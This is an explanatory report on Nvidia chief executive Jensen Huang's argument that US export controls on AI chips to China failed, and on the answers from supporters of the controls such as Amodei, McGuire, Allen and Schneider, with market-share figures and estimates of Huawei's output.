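# Jensen Huang's argument that US chip export controls on China failed

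## What Huang said in 2025 and how his argument runs

Jensen Huang is the co-founder and chief executive of Nvidia, the American company that sells the leading processors for training artificial intelligence (AI). On 21 May 2025, at a press session during the Computex trade show in Taipei, he discussed US controls on selling those processors to China and said that "the export control was a failure". An export control is a rule that forbids selling a listed product abroad or requires a government licence to do so. The United States had been tightening its controls on AI chips since October 2022, under a Democratic and then a Republican president. Huang said the controls had taken close to half of the Chinese market from Nvidia and spurred on rivals such as Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company that now designs its own AI chips, while Chinese AI research carried on as before. His larger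 claim was that a China cut off from American chips would build its own AI platform and sell it to the rest of the world.

### The rules up to May 2025

An AI chip is a processor built for the calculations that train and run AI models. Most of that work is multiplying large tables of numbers, and a graphics processing unit (GPU), a type of chip first used for video games, does many of these multiplications at once. Programmers use Nvidia's GPUs through CUDA, the company's software platform, which includes libraries of ready-made routines. Code written for CUDA has to be reworked before it runs on another maker's chip. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, credit CUDA with a good part of Nvidia's success and rate it ahead of the equivalents from its American rivals AMD and Intel.

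The first controls, of October 2022, covered chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more and scored at least 4,800 on what the Commerce Department calls total processing performance. This score is the chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles, so a chip that does 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 300 × 16 = 4,800. Nvidia's A100 and H100 met both conditions. The company then made the A800 and H800 for China, which were nearly the same chips with slower links to other chips, and in October 2023 the department banned those too. Under the January 2025 version of the controls, as Del Sozzo and colleagues describe it, a chip is covered if it scores at least 4,800, or if it scores at least 1,600 and has high performance for its area.

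Nvidia made its next product for China, the H20, much slower to stay under these limits. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that Nvidia's best chip of 2025 scored 23.6 times as high as the best one it could export under that year's rules, compared with 3.54 times under the 2022 rules. The score ignores memory, which the government targeted next. On 9 April 2025 it told Nvidia that exporting the H20 to China would require a licence, as would exporting any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth. In its filing to investors, NVIDIA (2025) gave the official reason, a risk that buyers would use the chips in a supercomputer in China or divert them to one, and said the requirement would last for "the indefinite future". Although this was formally a licence requirement, sales stopped and Huang called it a ban.

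The AI diffusion rule, which the Biden administration announced in its last days in January 2025, was a separate measure with a much wider reach. BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO praises Trump move to scrap some AI export curbs* (2025) reports that the rule divided the world into three tiers for buying advanced chips and blocked China entirely. China already could not buy those chips, but the limits on dozens of other countries were new. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, just before it was due to take effect, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia CEO takes a shot at U.S. policy*.

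### Three occasions and two targets

Huang spoke about these rules on 30 April, 19 May and 21 May 2025, and press reports often run the remarks together.

On 30 April, in Washington for a gathering of technology executives and legislators, Huang told reporters that "China is not behind," then immediately corrected himself: "China is right behind us. We're very, very close" (King and Hordern, 2025, *Nvidia CEO urges Trump to change rules for AI chip exports*). He was asking the administration to replace the diffusion rule with something that would speed up sales of American AI technology worldwide. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China is 'right behind' in AI* (Cove) reports that he called the contest "a long-term, infinite race" and praised Huawei's computing and networking.

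In the 19 May interview, *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Chip Controls* (2025), Huang told Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, that the diffusion rule was "exactly wrong for America". He argued that AI is a stack of layers (chips, data centres, models, applications) and that a country which wants to lead has to lead in all of them. In his view, a rule that protects one layer by keeping American chips out of foreign markets gives up the others, just when foreign competitors have caught up. They discussed the China controls only afterwards. Thompson suggested that with the diffusion rule going, Nvidia was halfway to what it wanted. Huang put it at 10%, because exclusion from China was the other 90%. He plainly thought the China controls did more harm, but he was describing the diffusion rule when he said "exactly wrong".

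Huang called export control a failure two days later. According to the transcript in Tom's Hardware's *Export control was a failure* (2025), he was talking about the H20 and the Chinese market when a journalist asked whether the policy upset him. He said he was not upset, that the policy was wrong, and that the evidence of the past four years showed it, and he concluded that it was a failure. He was therefore criticizing all the controls on China, including the H20 requirement that President Trump's own administration had imposed six weeks earlier. Later in the session, a Wall Street Journal reporter asked about the diffusion rule, and Huang replied that its assumptions had proved "fundamentally flawed". He was referring to the assumption that the United States is the only provider of AI.

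BNN Bloomberg joined the two answers in a single sentence and described the comments as aimed at the diffusion rule. BBC's *Nvidia boss calls US chip policy a 'failure'* (2025) likewise set the remark beside the news that Washington was dropping that rule. Dyos (2025), in *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips*, kept to the China controls. The diffusion rule never took effect, so it cannot have reduced Nvidia's market share, and Huang's evidence makes sense only as evidence about the China controls. Merging the two answers also turns the remark into criticism of President Biden alone, which Huang may not have minded. Sternlicht (2025), in *Nvidia's CEO blasted Trump policy that will cost the company $10.5 billion*, noted that on an earnings call a week later, Huang attacked the H20 requirement without mentioning Trump and then praised Trump by name for ending the diffusion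 rule.

### The argument in steps

Huang began with Nvidia's share of the Chinese market, which he said had fallen from nearly 95% at the start of the Biden administration to 50% by May 2025, with Chinese technology making up the rest. He gave no source for either figure. Nvidia's remaining share was also worth less than before, because the weakened chips it could legally sell fetched lower prices.

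Huang also argued that a Chinese laboratory that cannot get enough Nvidia chips will use "the second best", which he thought would often be good enough. A phone has room for only one chip, so that chip has to be good, but a data centre has room for two or four weaker chips in place of each strong one. This raises the electricity bill, which matters less in China because, as he told Tom's Hardware and the other outlets in the room, power is cheap and land is plentiful. He expected the H20 requirement to fail for the same reason. The argument depends on Chinese factories being able to make the extra chips, and Huang gave little evidence that they could. In NVIDIA's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), a week after Computex, he said that US policy rested on the assumption that China cannot make AI chips and called that assumption "clearly wrong", but the only support he offered was that China has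 "enormous manufacturing capability".

Every order that Nvidia cannot fill is also revenue for a Chinese competitor. Huang said the controls had given local companies "the spirit, the energy, and the government support" to move faster. The investor Brad Gerstner, who interviewed him that September, made the commercial point more sharply than Huang had. He argued that the controls let Huawei collect monopoly profits at home and spend them on catching up.

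Huang also said repeatedly that half of the world's AI researchers are Chinese, and that they will do good work on whatever machines they have. At Computex he described these researchers as being in China, but in the Stratechery interview he included Chinese researchers abroad, pointing out how many work at Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, three leading Western AI companies. Only the Computex version supports his claim about China's own market, because a researcher who has moved to California is lost to Huawei as a customer. His favourite example was DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose model R1 anyone can download free. DeepSeek had built R1 on Nvidia chips, and Huang called it "a gift to us", because a popular free model that runs well on Nvidia hardware gives people a reason to buy that hardware.

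Huang's case depends mostly on his argument about platforms. On the earnings call he said that "the platform that wins the AI developers wins AI". In CSIS's *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI* (2025), a conversation at a Washington think tank, he defined a platform as something on which other people build. A platform gets stronger through a loop. The more chips of one kind are already in use (the installed base), the more developers write for them. More developers produce better applications, which increase chip sales and enlarge the installed base again. Nvidia has had this loop with CUDA for nearly two decades. A developer in Shenzhen who has to work on Huawei chips starts the same loop for Huawei, because he finds the faults in its software and writes the missing routines, which makes it easier for the next customer to choose Huawei.

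Huang argued that the loop would extend beyond China, and his precedent was 5G, the mobile network standard. Huawei's home market of a billion phone users gave it the scale to equip the countries of the Belt and Road, China's programme of infrastructure projects abroad, even though people thought policy had isolated the company inside China. He expected the same to happen with AI, because whoever arrives first in a country builds the local ecosystem, and customers who depend on an ecosystem are reluctant to leave it.

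The strongest version of Huang's argument is that the controls trade a lasting US advantage for a temporary one. It does not depend on his claim at Computex that "nothing changed" under the controls. Even if they did slow Chinese laboratories down, the delay would last only until Chinese chips were good enough, while developers who had rewritten their work for a Chinese platform would have little reason to return to an American one.

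How much of this can be put down to the controls depends on what China would have done without them, and Huang was not quite consistent on that point. When Thompson asked whether the restrictions had pushed Chinese engineers to do better work, Huang answered that there was "no question", but that he had "fully expected China to be there every step of the way". If Huawei would have become a rival anyway, the controls only sped up its rise or made it richer, which is a weaker charge than saying they created it. The 5G example has a similar gap. It shows that a protected home market can launch an exporter, but not whether Beijing would have protected that market anyway.

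Gerstner put to Huang the sceptic's view that he just wants to sell more chips. In The Singju Post's (2025) transcript, Huang replied that wanting the American economy to grow "doesn't make me wrong". Huang is right that his interest in selling chips does not refute his argument, but it is a good reason to check his figures against other sources.

### The cost figures

In April 2025 Nvidia told investors to expect up to about $5.5 billion in charges for H20 inventory and purchase commitments. Huang gave Thompson that figure on 19 May and said no company had ever written off so much inventory. The charge Nvidia reported in its quarterly results on 28 May was lower, at $4.5 billion, because the company had reused some of the materials.

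A write-off records money already spent on goods that no longer have a buyer, so it does not include lost sales. Huang put those at $15 billion, and the loss in US taxes at perhaps $3 billion. NVIDIA (2025) accounts for about $10.5 billion of the lost sales, made up of $2.5 billion of H20 orders that it could not ship in the quarter to 27 April and about $8 billion that it expected to lose in the next quarter. When an analyst on the NVIDIA call asked about the remainder, the chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said there were later orders the company would be unable to fill, but gave no amount. These losses did not put Nvidia in difficulty. Its revenue in the quarter to 27 April was $44.1 billion, 69% more than a year before, even though H20 sales had stopped partway through.

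The $50 billion that Huang mentioned most often is the size of the whole Chinese market for AI chips, of which Nvidia would have had some share. In a television interview on 6 May, which Fortune (2025) reported, he said the market would reach that size in "the next couple or three years" and that missing it would be "a tremendous loss". At Computex two weeks later, he said it would reach that size the following year and described the figure as his guess.

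### "Nanoseconds behind"

Huang's language grew stronger in the autumn. Washington had agreed in July to let H20 sales resume, but Windows Central's *They're nanoseconds behind us* recounts that Chinese officials were by then urging companies not to buy the chip, and Nvidia was still shut out. In the September conversation with Gerstner, Huang recalled hearing people say that China could never build AI chips, that it could not manufacture, and that it was two or three years behind. "Come on," he said. "They're nanoseconds behind us." The phrase is an exaggeration, and in context it concerns chips and factories at least as much as AI models.

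He used it again in November 2025, after the White House had declined to let Nvidia sell its newer Blackwell chips to China. Headlines reported Huang as saying that China was winning the AI race, but the written statement that Nvidia posted was more guarded. Combs quotes it in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang issues China warning after victory lap in Washington*, saying that "China is nanoseconds behind America in AI" and that "it's vital that America wins by racing ahead and winning developers". Huang was warning that the United States could lose and asking for Nvidia to be allowed to compete.

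A month later, on 3 December, John Hamre of CSIS asked Huang about his remark that China would win the AI race. "It was a very good headline," Huang said, but he complained that it had left out his qualifications. He then compared the two countries at each layer of AI. He said China has twice as much energy as the United States and builds data centres far faster, while the Americans are "generations ahead" on chips. He put the US lead in the most advanced models at perhaps six months, but said China is well ahead in models that anyone can download and its public is readier to use AI. This was Huang's most careful assessment of 2025, and its account of chips is hard to reconcile with his earlier remark that China was nanoseconds behind.

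Huang addressed that tension by pointing to growth rates. He said China's semiconductor industry was doubling every year, against growth of 20–30% a year elsewhere, and that at those rates it "doesn't take long to catch up". The arithmetic is right. If the rest of the world grows by 25% a year, an industry one-tenth the size that doubles annually draws level in about five years. But few industries double five times in a row, and output figures don't measure how good each chip is.

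### Thompson and Mueller

Two commentators share Huang's conclusion but reach it by different routes. Thompson told Huang that he agreed with him, but his own objection is that Washington restricted the wrong product. In the Stratechery interview, he calls it "precisely backwards" to limit chips while letting China have all the chipmaking equipment it wants, since equipment is easier to track. He overstated China's access to equipment, because the 2022 controls also covered tools for making advanced chips. His position still differs from Huang's usual argument. By preferring to restrict equipment, Thompson accepts that the United States can and should slow China's chip industry, and if China cannot make enough good chips of its own, it has no hardware on which to build a rival platform.

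Huang was still pressing his case in an interview in April 2026. He left his post in November 2026, and NVIDIA reinstated him as chief executive on 23 November. The episode prompted Milton Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project, to revisit the export controls in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*. Mueller argues that the controls push Chinese firms towards local suppliers and so help to build the competitor that Washington fears. He says they rest on three false premises: that AI is a weapon in a winner-takes-all arms race, that the United States can stunt China's digital sector through its control of semiconductors, and that restricting access to American products will keep America ahead. He compares the controls to Washington's attempt in the 1990s to restrict exports of cryptography, which it also treated as a weapon. Businesses and civil society forced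 the government to back down, and American companies went on to lead the market.

Huang wants America to win the race, but Mueller thinks there is nothing to win, only companies whose market shares rise and fall with the quality and price of what they sell. He also complains that the American debate ignores China's own policy, citing the $47 billion chip fund Beijing launched in May 2024 and its efforts to turn Chinese companies away from Nvidia. But those facts complicate the case against the controls, because a government that spends that much on self-sufficiency, and discourages purchases of Nvidia chips even when they are available, might well have built up Huawei whatever the United States did.

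## How supporters of the controls answer

Supporters of the controls accept that Nvidia has lost much of its Chinese business but deny that this makes the policy a failure. Four of them have argued this at length: Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic; Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations; Gregory Allen of CSIS, the think tank that later hosted Huang; and Jordan Schneider, who runs the newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put most of their points to Huang in the April 2026 episode *Jensen Huang*, in which the two argued for more than half an hour about selling chips to China. Patel said he was unsure of his own view and was playing devil's advocate.

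### What the controls were for

When the Bureau of Industry and Security announced the controls on 7 October 2022, officials said they wanted to restrict China's ability to buy and make high-end chips with military uses, citing weapons, military planning and human rights abuses (*Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2022). They did not mention any American company's market share. According to Arnold & Porter (2022), officials at a briefing six days later tied the rules to a remark by Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, that the United States should "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in key technologies.

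McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit* (December 2025), describes the aim more broadly, as stopping China from developing or running AI models at scale. He thinks China equals or surpasses the United States in data, researchers, algorithms, applications and electricity, so computing power is the only advantage the United States has. He would therefore judge the policy by the total computing power China can obtain (the number of chips multiplied by the performance of each).

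By that standard, Nvidia's lost market share is a downside of the policy but little evidence of whether it worked, since any ban on selling a product in a country will reduce the seller's share there. Huang's other complaint, about Huawei, is harder to dismiss. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* lists the Biden administration's goals, which included preventing China from making its own high-end chips and chipmaking equipment. If the controls have helped Huawei make high-end chips, they have worked against one of their own aims.

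Supporters expect the controls to delay China, not stop it permanently. Allen, in CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (March 2025), wrote that controls can at best slow Chinese efforts, and that a US lead of more than a year or two is unrealistic even if the controls are very aggressive. Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), argued that a short lead could still be worth having. He expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would require millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could get that many chips, both countries would have such systems, and China might direct more of its talent and industry to military uses. If it could not, only the United States and its allies would have them for a time. Because AI can help build better AI, they might then be able to make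 their lead last.

Amodei and Huang disagree about which advantage lasts. Huang thinks developers tend to stay with the computing platform they have settled on, while Amodei thinks the first country with AI that improves AI may be impossible to catch. That possibility depends on the next few years being decisive. When Patel spoke of "these few critical years", Huang asked which year he meant, then said that if those years were critical, the world's AI models had better be built on American technology during them. When Patel asked how that would stop a more advanced Chinese model from launching cyberattacks, Huang said there was "no guarantee either way".

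Amodei wrote his essay days after the release of R1, the DeepSeek model that Huang later used as evidence that Chinese research was doing fine. He pointed to reports that DeepSeek had about 50,000 Nvidia chips, and said the controls were not designed to keep out a few tens of thousands. Some of those chips were legal when DeepSeek acquired them. Allen blames this on a loophole in the 2022 rules that let Nvidia sell the A800 and H800. Officials expected a redesign for China to take years, but Nvidia could turn finished A100s into A800s by blowing tiny fuses built into them. Former officials told CSIS that the government understood the problem by December 2022, ten months before it closed the loophole. Supporters take this failure as a reason to write tighter controls.

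### Beijing's plans before 2022

If China was already determined to replace American chips, the controls cannot have given it the idea. Allen describes this history in two CSIS papers, *China's New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War* and *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*. Glenn Tiffert gives China's 2015 chip targets in a timeline published by the Hoover Institution.

| Year | What Beijing did |
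|---|---|
| 2006 | Made self-sufficiency in semiconductor technology a goal of its long-range science plan |
| 2014 | Launched a national chip fund, the "Big Fund", with about $21 billion |
| 2015 | Set targets, under the industrial strategy Made in China 2025, of 40% self-sufficiency in chips by 2020 and 70% by 2025, with separate targets for chipmaking tools |
| 2019 | Added about $35 billion to the Big Fund |
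| 2020 | Exempted most chip companies from most import duties and profit taxes, and told local governments to do all they could for the industry |

By 2020 the Communist Party had also ordered government agencies and many state companies to remove all foreign technology within three years. A senior American official told CSIS that before October 2022, "on a scale of one to ten, China was already an eleven".

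This history only partly supports Allen. He identifies the turning point as April 2018, when Washington barred the telecommunications company ZTE from buying American chips after it broke the terms of a sanctions settlement. The ban, which nearly bankrupted ZTE, was itself a US export control. Allen writes that self-sufficiency had until then been one economic goal among many, and that it now became an urgent matter of national security. From 2019 on, the Chinese chipmaker Yangtze Memory had more than 800 people working to remove American technology from its supply chain, although no significant control yet applied to it. Beijing's drive therefore began before the 2022 rules, but American restrictions had intensified it. Allen's conclusion that the United States had already incurred most of the Chinese mistrust by the time Biden took office, and that holding back would not have restored trust,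 is narrower and sounder.

Huang could reply that, by his own figures, Nvidia still had nearly 95% of the market in 2021, so fifteen years of Chinese planning had hardly reduced its share. But an earlier control had helped Nvidia reach that position. According to CSIS, Huawei had an AI chip ready for production in 2020 at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, until the first Trump administration cut off Huawei's access to TSMC.

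Allen agrees that the controls increased China's desire to replace foreign suppliers, but argues that its ability to do so also depends on foreign parts and expertise that the controls withhold. *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, by colleagues of his at CSIS, goes further and attributes to the controls a major shift towards Chinese-made chips, most visible in older types of chip.

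### Does every extra chip matter?

Patel told Huang that there was no key threshold of compute and that "any marginal compute is helpful". Amodei gives the reasoning in his essay, arguing that results improve smoothly as training runs get larger. In his invented example, a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of a set of coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. On those numbers, each doubling of spending adds about six percentage points, however much a laboratory already spends. A technique that halves costs would let a laboratory reach 40% for $5 million, but Amodei says companies put such savings into stronger models and keep buying chips.

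By the same numbers, raising spending by 1% adds less than a tenth of a percentage point, so a small shipment of chips would hardly matter and the supporters' argument depends on large sales. McGuire's concern is the H200, which the Trump administration approved for China in December 2025 and which has over six times the processing power of the H20. He calculates that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than its own factories could make in any year before 2028 or 2029.

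Compute also matters after training, because every running copy of a model needs chips. Patel's example was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced days earlier and withheld from the public because it was so good at finding security flaws. He argued that a million AI hackers are far more dangerous than a thousand. He also argued that American laboratories had reached this ability first because they had more compute, which left time to repair software. Huang answered that China already had enough compute for this purpose. Schneider objected, in ChinaTalk's *Notes on Jensen v Dwarkesh* (April 2026), that armies always benefit from more compute and that inventing better algorithms takes compute too. But he was less impressed than Patel by the cyber example, because he expected defenders to adapt and any first mover's advantage in software to be short.

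Huang wanted Patel to acknowledge in return that "any marginal sales for the American technology industry is beneficial". He said Patel's logic would apply equally to ordinary processors, memory and electricity. Patel pointed out that the US government does restrict equipment for making the most advanced memory.

Allen's work contains a better answer to the point about sales. Nvidia could not make enough chips to satisfy its customers, so each one sold to China would have left a buyer elsewhere, usually in the United States, without one. Huang told Patel earlier in the same interview that demand still exceeded supply, although he thought no shortage of components would last more than two or three years. While chips are short, a sale to China mostly changes who gets the chip and adds little to American industry's sales.

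Amodei rejects the idea that selling AI chips to China helps America by spreading its technology. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he compared such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and then boasting that Boeing had made the missile casings. He repeated the North Korean comparison that month in an interview at Davos, reported in Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026). Huang called the Boeing line "lunacy" when Patel put it to him, and he rejected a milder comparison with enriched uranium because China can make AI chips itself. Amodei does assume in his comparison that a chip is above all a weapon, but his objection doesn't depend on that assumption, because whoever runs a model has the power to use it, no matter who made the hardware.

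### Cars, phones and platforms

Huang's platform argument implies that selling to China would keep Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia. Patel replied that Tesla and Apple sold excellent cars and phones in China without locking it in, and that Chinese companies built their own and now dominate. Allen had made the same point in more detail. Tesla's Shanghai factory buys over 95% of its parts locally, and the suppliers it helped to develop now serve its Chinese competitors. China also came to dominate solar cells, and the equipment for making them, without any American export controls. Allen uses these cases to show that open trade does not protect against a Chinese rival, though he does not claim that controls would have prevented these outcomes.

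Huang answered, "We are not a car." He argued that drivers can change brands with each purchase, but software ties users to a type of processor, and he cited the long lives of x86 and ARM, the two main processor designs in computers and phones. He is right that the cases differ, but Patel gave the counterexample of Anthropic, which already runs its models on Google's and Amazon's chips as well as Nvidia's. Huang conceded that switching was possible but said it took a lot of work, and that customers in poorer countries would want something that ran well out of the box. This suggests that lock-in is weaker among the large, skilled laboratories whose models worry Washington most than among ordinary buyers.

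Huang said policies like those Patel was defending had driven the American telecommunications industry out of most of the world, but he did not name the policies or the companies. Schneider rejects this comparison and similar ones to cars and solar panels. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* (2025), he told McGuire that Chinese firms had won those markets against weak or indifferent Western competitors, whereas in AI chips they face Nvidia and TSMC, backed by the world's capital.

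### Can both of Huang's claims be true?

Patel then accused Huang of contradicting himself by saying both that Nvidia would beat Huawei in China because its chips are much better, and that China would do the same things without Nvidia's chips. Huang saw no contradiction, and said that without a better choice, "you'll take the only choice you have".

That explains who gets the order, because a buyer may well prefer Nvidia and settle for Huawei, but it does not show that the buyer does equally well with Huawei's chips. Patel pressed Huang on this, saying that better chips mean more compute and therefore better models. Huang first said his chips were better because they were easier to program, and then said, "of course we're going to send them compute. So what?" He argued that the benefits to American technology were worth it. By then he was weighing a drawback against a benefit, which is reasonable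 but different from saying that the controls left Chinese AI unharmed. He also said that nobody was proposing to sell China everything, and that the United States should always have the best chips, the most chips and the first ones, so he and his critics agree that some limit should exist.

The effect of selling Nvidia's chips to China depends largely on whether they would replace Huawei's chips or add to them. If Huawei can make all the chips China wants, each Nvidia sale takes revenue from Huawei and adds relatively little to China's compute. If Huawei can already sell everything it makes, as McGuire believes, Nvidia's sales add their full computing power to China's total without reducing Huawei's revenue, though they might still keep developers on CUDA.

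### Chips or the tools that make them

Supporters differ over which restrictions matter most. Amodei would deny China chips, chipmaking tools and data centres. Schneider asks in his notes on the interview whether chip exports are a "red herring". China's compute depends on both the chips it buys and the chips it makes, and he complains that Washington has argued about sales while doing almost nothing new to limit production. He writes that Chinese factories could not produce even their present output without foreign tools. In April 2026 he was looking to Congress to pass the MATCH Act, a bill that would extend tool controls from named companies to all of China, cover servicing of installed machines, and give allies a deadline to comply.

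McGuire agrees that limited access to chipmaking tools holds China back, and calls advanced chipmaking the hardest thing on earth for China to reproduce. He thinks this makes chip sales more dangerous, because imports would relieve a shortage that Chinese factories cannot. Allen worries more about enforcement. His sources told him that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, had obtained restricted American equipment from other Chinese firms, which had bought it legally by promising to make only older chips. He thinks aggressive controls with large loopholes are the worst policy, since the United States then bears nearly all the drawbacks and gets none of the strategic benefit. Unlike Thompson, none of the four proposes restricting tools instead of chips.

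### Who stands to gain

Both sides have money at stake. According to McGuire, Nvidia earned 20–25% of its revenue in China before the controls. Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories, and American AI companies benefit when scarce chips stay in the United States. Anthropic also campaigns on the issue. Its May 2026 policy paper, quoted in Backer (2026), called it "essential" for the United States and its allies to stay ahead of authoritarian governments such as China's. Huang told Patel that America was giving up the Chinese market "all for the benefit of one company".

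Amodei has interests on both sides, though. eWeek's *Davos 2026* (2026) notes that Microsoft and Nvidia had announced plans in November 2025 to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, so at Davos he was attacking a decision that favoured one of his own investors. Schneider thinks only Nvidia and its rival AMD gain from chip exports, and he is surprised that more American AI companies do not back limits on them. He suspects that these companies fear for their own supply of chips, although Huang denied to Patel that Nvidia would retaliate by restricting it.

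McGuire doesn't sell chips or models, but he worked on these questions in the Biden White House, so he is partly defending his own record. He also gave a reason to question Huang's evidence. Once Washington began to allow exports of chips slightly better than the best Chinese ones, American chipmakers could win permission to sell more by exaggerating how good Chinese chips were and how many China could make.

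## Did the controls build up Huawei?

American export controls both help and hurt Huawei. When the US stops Nvidia from selling a chip in China, customers turn to Huawei. But the US also restricts China's access to the machines that make advanced chips and to the memory that AI chips need, which limits how many chips Huawei can deliver. Huang talks mostly about the customers Huawei gains, and McGuire mostly about the limits on its production. The controls could well have made Huawei richer and still left it short of chips.

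Huawei was designing AI chips well before October 2022. 华尔街见闻's *华为AI芯片来时的路*, a digest of a Chinese book on the company's Ascend chips, traces the project to a meeting in Shanghai in June 2017. It also says that Huawei's head of chips, He Tingbo, asked Huang in January 2016 to license Nvidia's mobile phone technology, and Huang refused on the spot. McGuire told ChinaTalk that Huawei's first large AI chip, manufactured by TSMC, was on paper the most powerful in the world in 2019. After the Trump administration cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020, he said, the company made no AI chips until 2024, and the one it made then was substantially worse. The chip controls therefore did not turn Huawei into a chip designer, but they did remove much of its competition after an earlier American control had forced it out of the market.

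### Nvidia's share of the market

Huang's starting figure of nearly 95% dates from early 2021, more than a year and a half before the first AI chip controls. Huawei had lost TSMC as a supplier only months earlier, so any recovery by Huawei would have lowered the figure.

His figure of 50% for May 2025 looks too low, at least if it refers to revenue. Tom's Hardware, writing in 2026, reports that only 18 months earlier Nvidia supplied the vast majority of the AI chips that Chinese cloud companies used. Nvidia's own accounts also suggest a higher figure. In May 2025 the company expected to lose about $8 billion of H20 sales in a single quarter. Arámburo, relaying a Financial Times report for Reuters, puts Huawei's AI chip revenue for all of 2025 at $7.5 billion, less than $2 billion a quarter. With those H20 sales, Nvidia would have outsold Huawei by about four to one. This comparison leaves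 out smaller Chinese makers such as Cambricon, and some Chinese customers may have ordered early because they feared a ban. Counting chips instead of dollars might also give a result closer to Huang's. Still, the comparison suggests that Nvidia lost most of its Chinese business after April 2025, because of the H20 requirement and Beijing's discouragement of purchases, rather than gradually from 2022.

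Huang later said that Nvidia's share in China had fallen to zero. The Financial Times' *Huawei's AI chip sales surge as Nvidia stalls in China* forecasts that Huawei will take the largest share of the Chinese market in 2026. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, reports a similar outlook for AI servers. Huawei's Eric Xu said in the autumn that Ascend chips already outsold Nvidia's in China, though ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reports that Huawei acknowledged data on Nvidia's share are hard to collect.

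The figure of zero was not accurate for all of 2026, because Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Huawei expected about $12 billion from AI chips over the year, an average of $3 billion a quarter, so the two companies' sales may have been fairly close in those three months.

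Huawei's share of sales in China doesn't measure how much computing power it supplies. If Nvidia leaves the market, Huawei's share will rise even if it makes no more chips. Huawei can also lead in China while supplying a small part of the world's computing power. The research institute Epoch AI, quoted by The Wire China, estimates that Huawei accounted for 6% of the AI chips sold worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, or half that after adjusting for its chips' weaker performance.

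### McGuire's forecast

In a December 2025 study, McGuire estimated how much computing power Huawei can produce. He took each chip's total processing performance (the score used in the export rules) from roadmaps that Nvidia and Huawei had published that year, and multiplied it by an estimate of how many chips its maker would produce. For Nvidia's 2025 output, he relied on Huang's statement that the company would make four to five million chips. For Huawei, he used a median case, at the high end of public estimates for 2025, and a generous case with twice as many chips.

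| Year | Nvidia's chips | Huawei's chips, median case | Huawei's chips, generous case | Huawei's compute as a share of Nvidia's, generous case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4.5 million | 400,000 | 800,000 | about 5% |
| 2026 | 6.75 million | 1 million | 2 million | about 4% |
| 2027 | 10.1 million | 2 million | 4 million | about 2% |

In the median case, Huawei's share starts below 3% and falls to 1% by 2027, even though its output grows fivefold, because Nvidia's chips improve much faster. McGuire calculates that the best American chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's best in late 2025 and would be seventeen times as powerful by the second half of 2027. The 2027 ratio depends on which chips one compares, and in the ChinaTalk interview that autumn, McGuire had put it at 26.

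One of McGuire's inferences from Huawei's roadmap is questionable. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip of 2025, scores higher than the 950 models planned for 2026, and he suggests that Huawei may therefore be struggling to make advanced chips in China. But the 910C has two processors in one package, and McGuire had acknowledged on ChinaTalk that the newer chip might have only one. A single processor that scores nearly as well as the older pair would be an improvement.

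Schneider asked McGuire whether Huawei should be compared with Nvidia's total output, since Nvidia supplies the world and Huawei only China. McGuire answered that well over half of the world's AI compute is in the United States, and that Huawei would have to satisfy its home market before it could export much. This is a good reply to Huang's fear that Huawei will equip other countries as it did with 5G, but a weaker one to Huang's complaint about China itself. Huawei can displace Nvidia there without matching its output if Beijing keeps Nvidia out.

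### Chips, dies and memory

Estimates of Huawei's production in 2025 differ by a factor of five. The Commerce Department said that China would make 200,000 AI chips, and people familiar with Huawei's plans said 300,000 to 400,000. ComSoc Techblog's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* relays a later Bloomberg report that Huawei planned to make 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output, which implies about 300,000 in 2025. The highest estimate, one million chips sold in 2025, came from a report obtained by The Wire China, which Nvidia gave to the US government that year while lobbying for permission to sell better chips. Nvidia had done no modelling of its own and relied on think tanks, consultants and banks.

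Part of the disagreement arises because some estimates count dies and others count finished chips. A die is the piece of silicon that does the calculating. Each of Huawei's 910C chips needs two dies, along with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), fast memory stacked beside the processor. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei could produce as many as 1.5 million dies in 2025, enough for 750,000 910Cs, but would finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips because it lacked memory. The United States had restricted exports of HBM in December 2024. If SemiAnalysis was right, the shortage of memory limited Huawei's output more than its supply of dies did.

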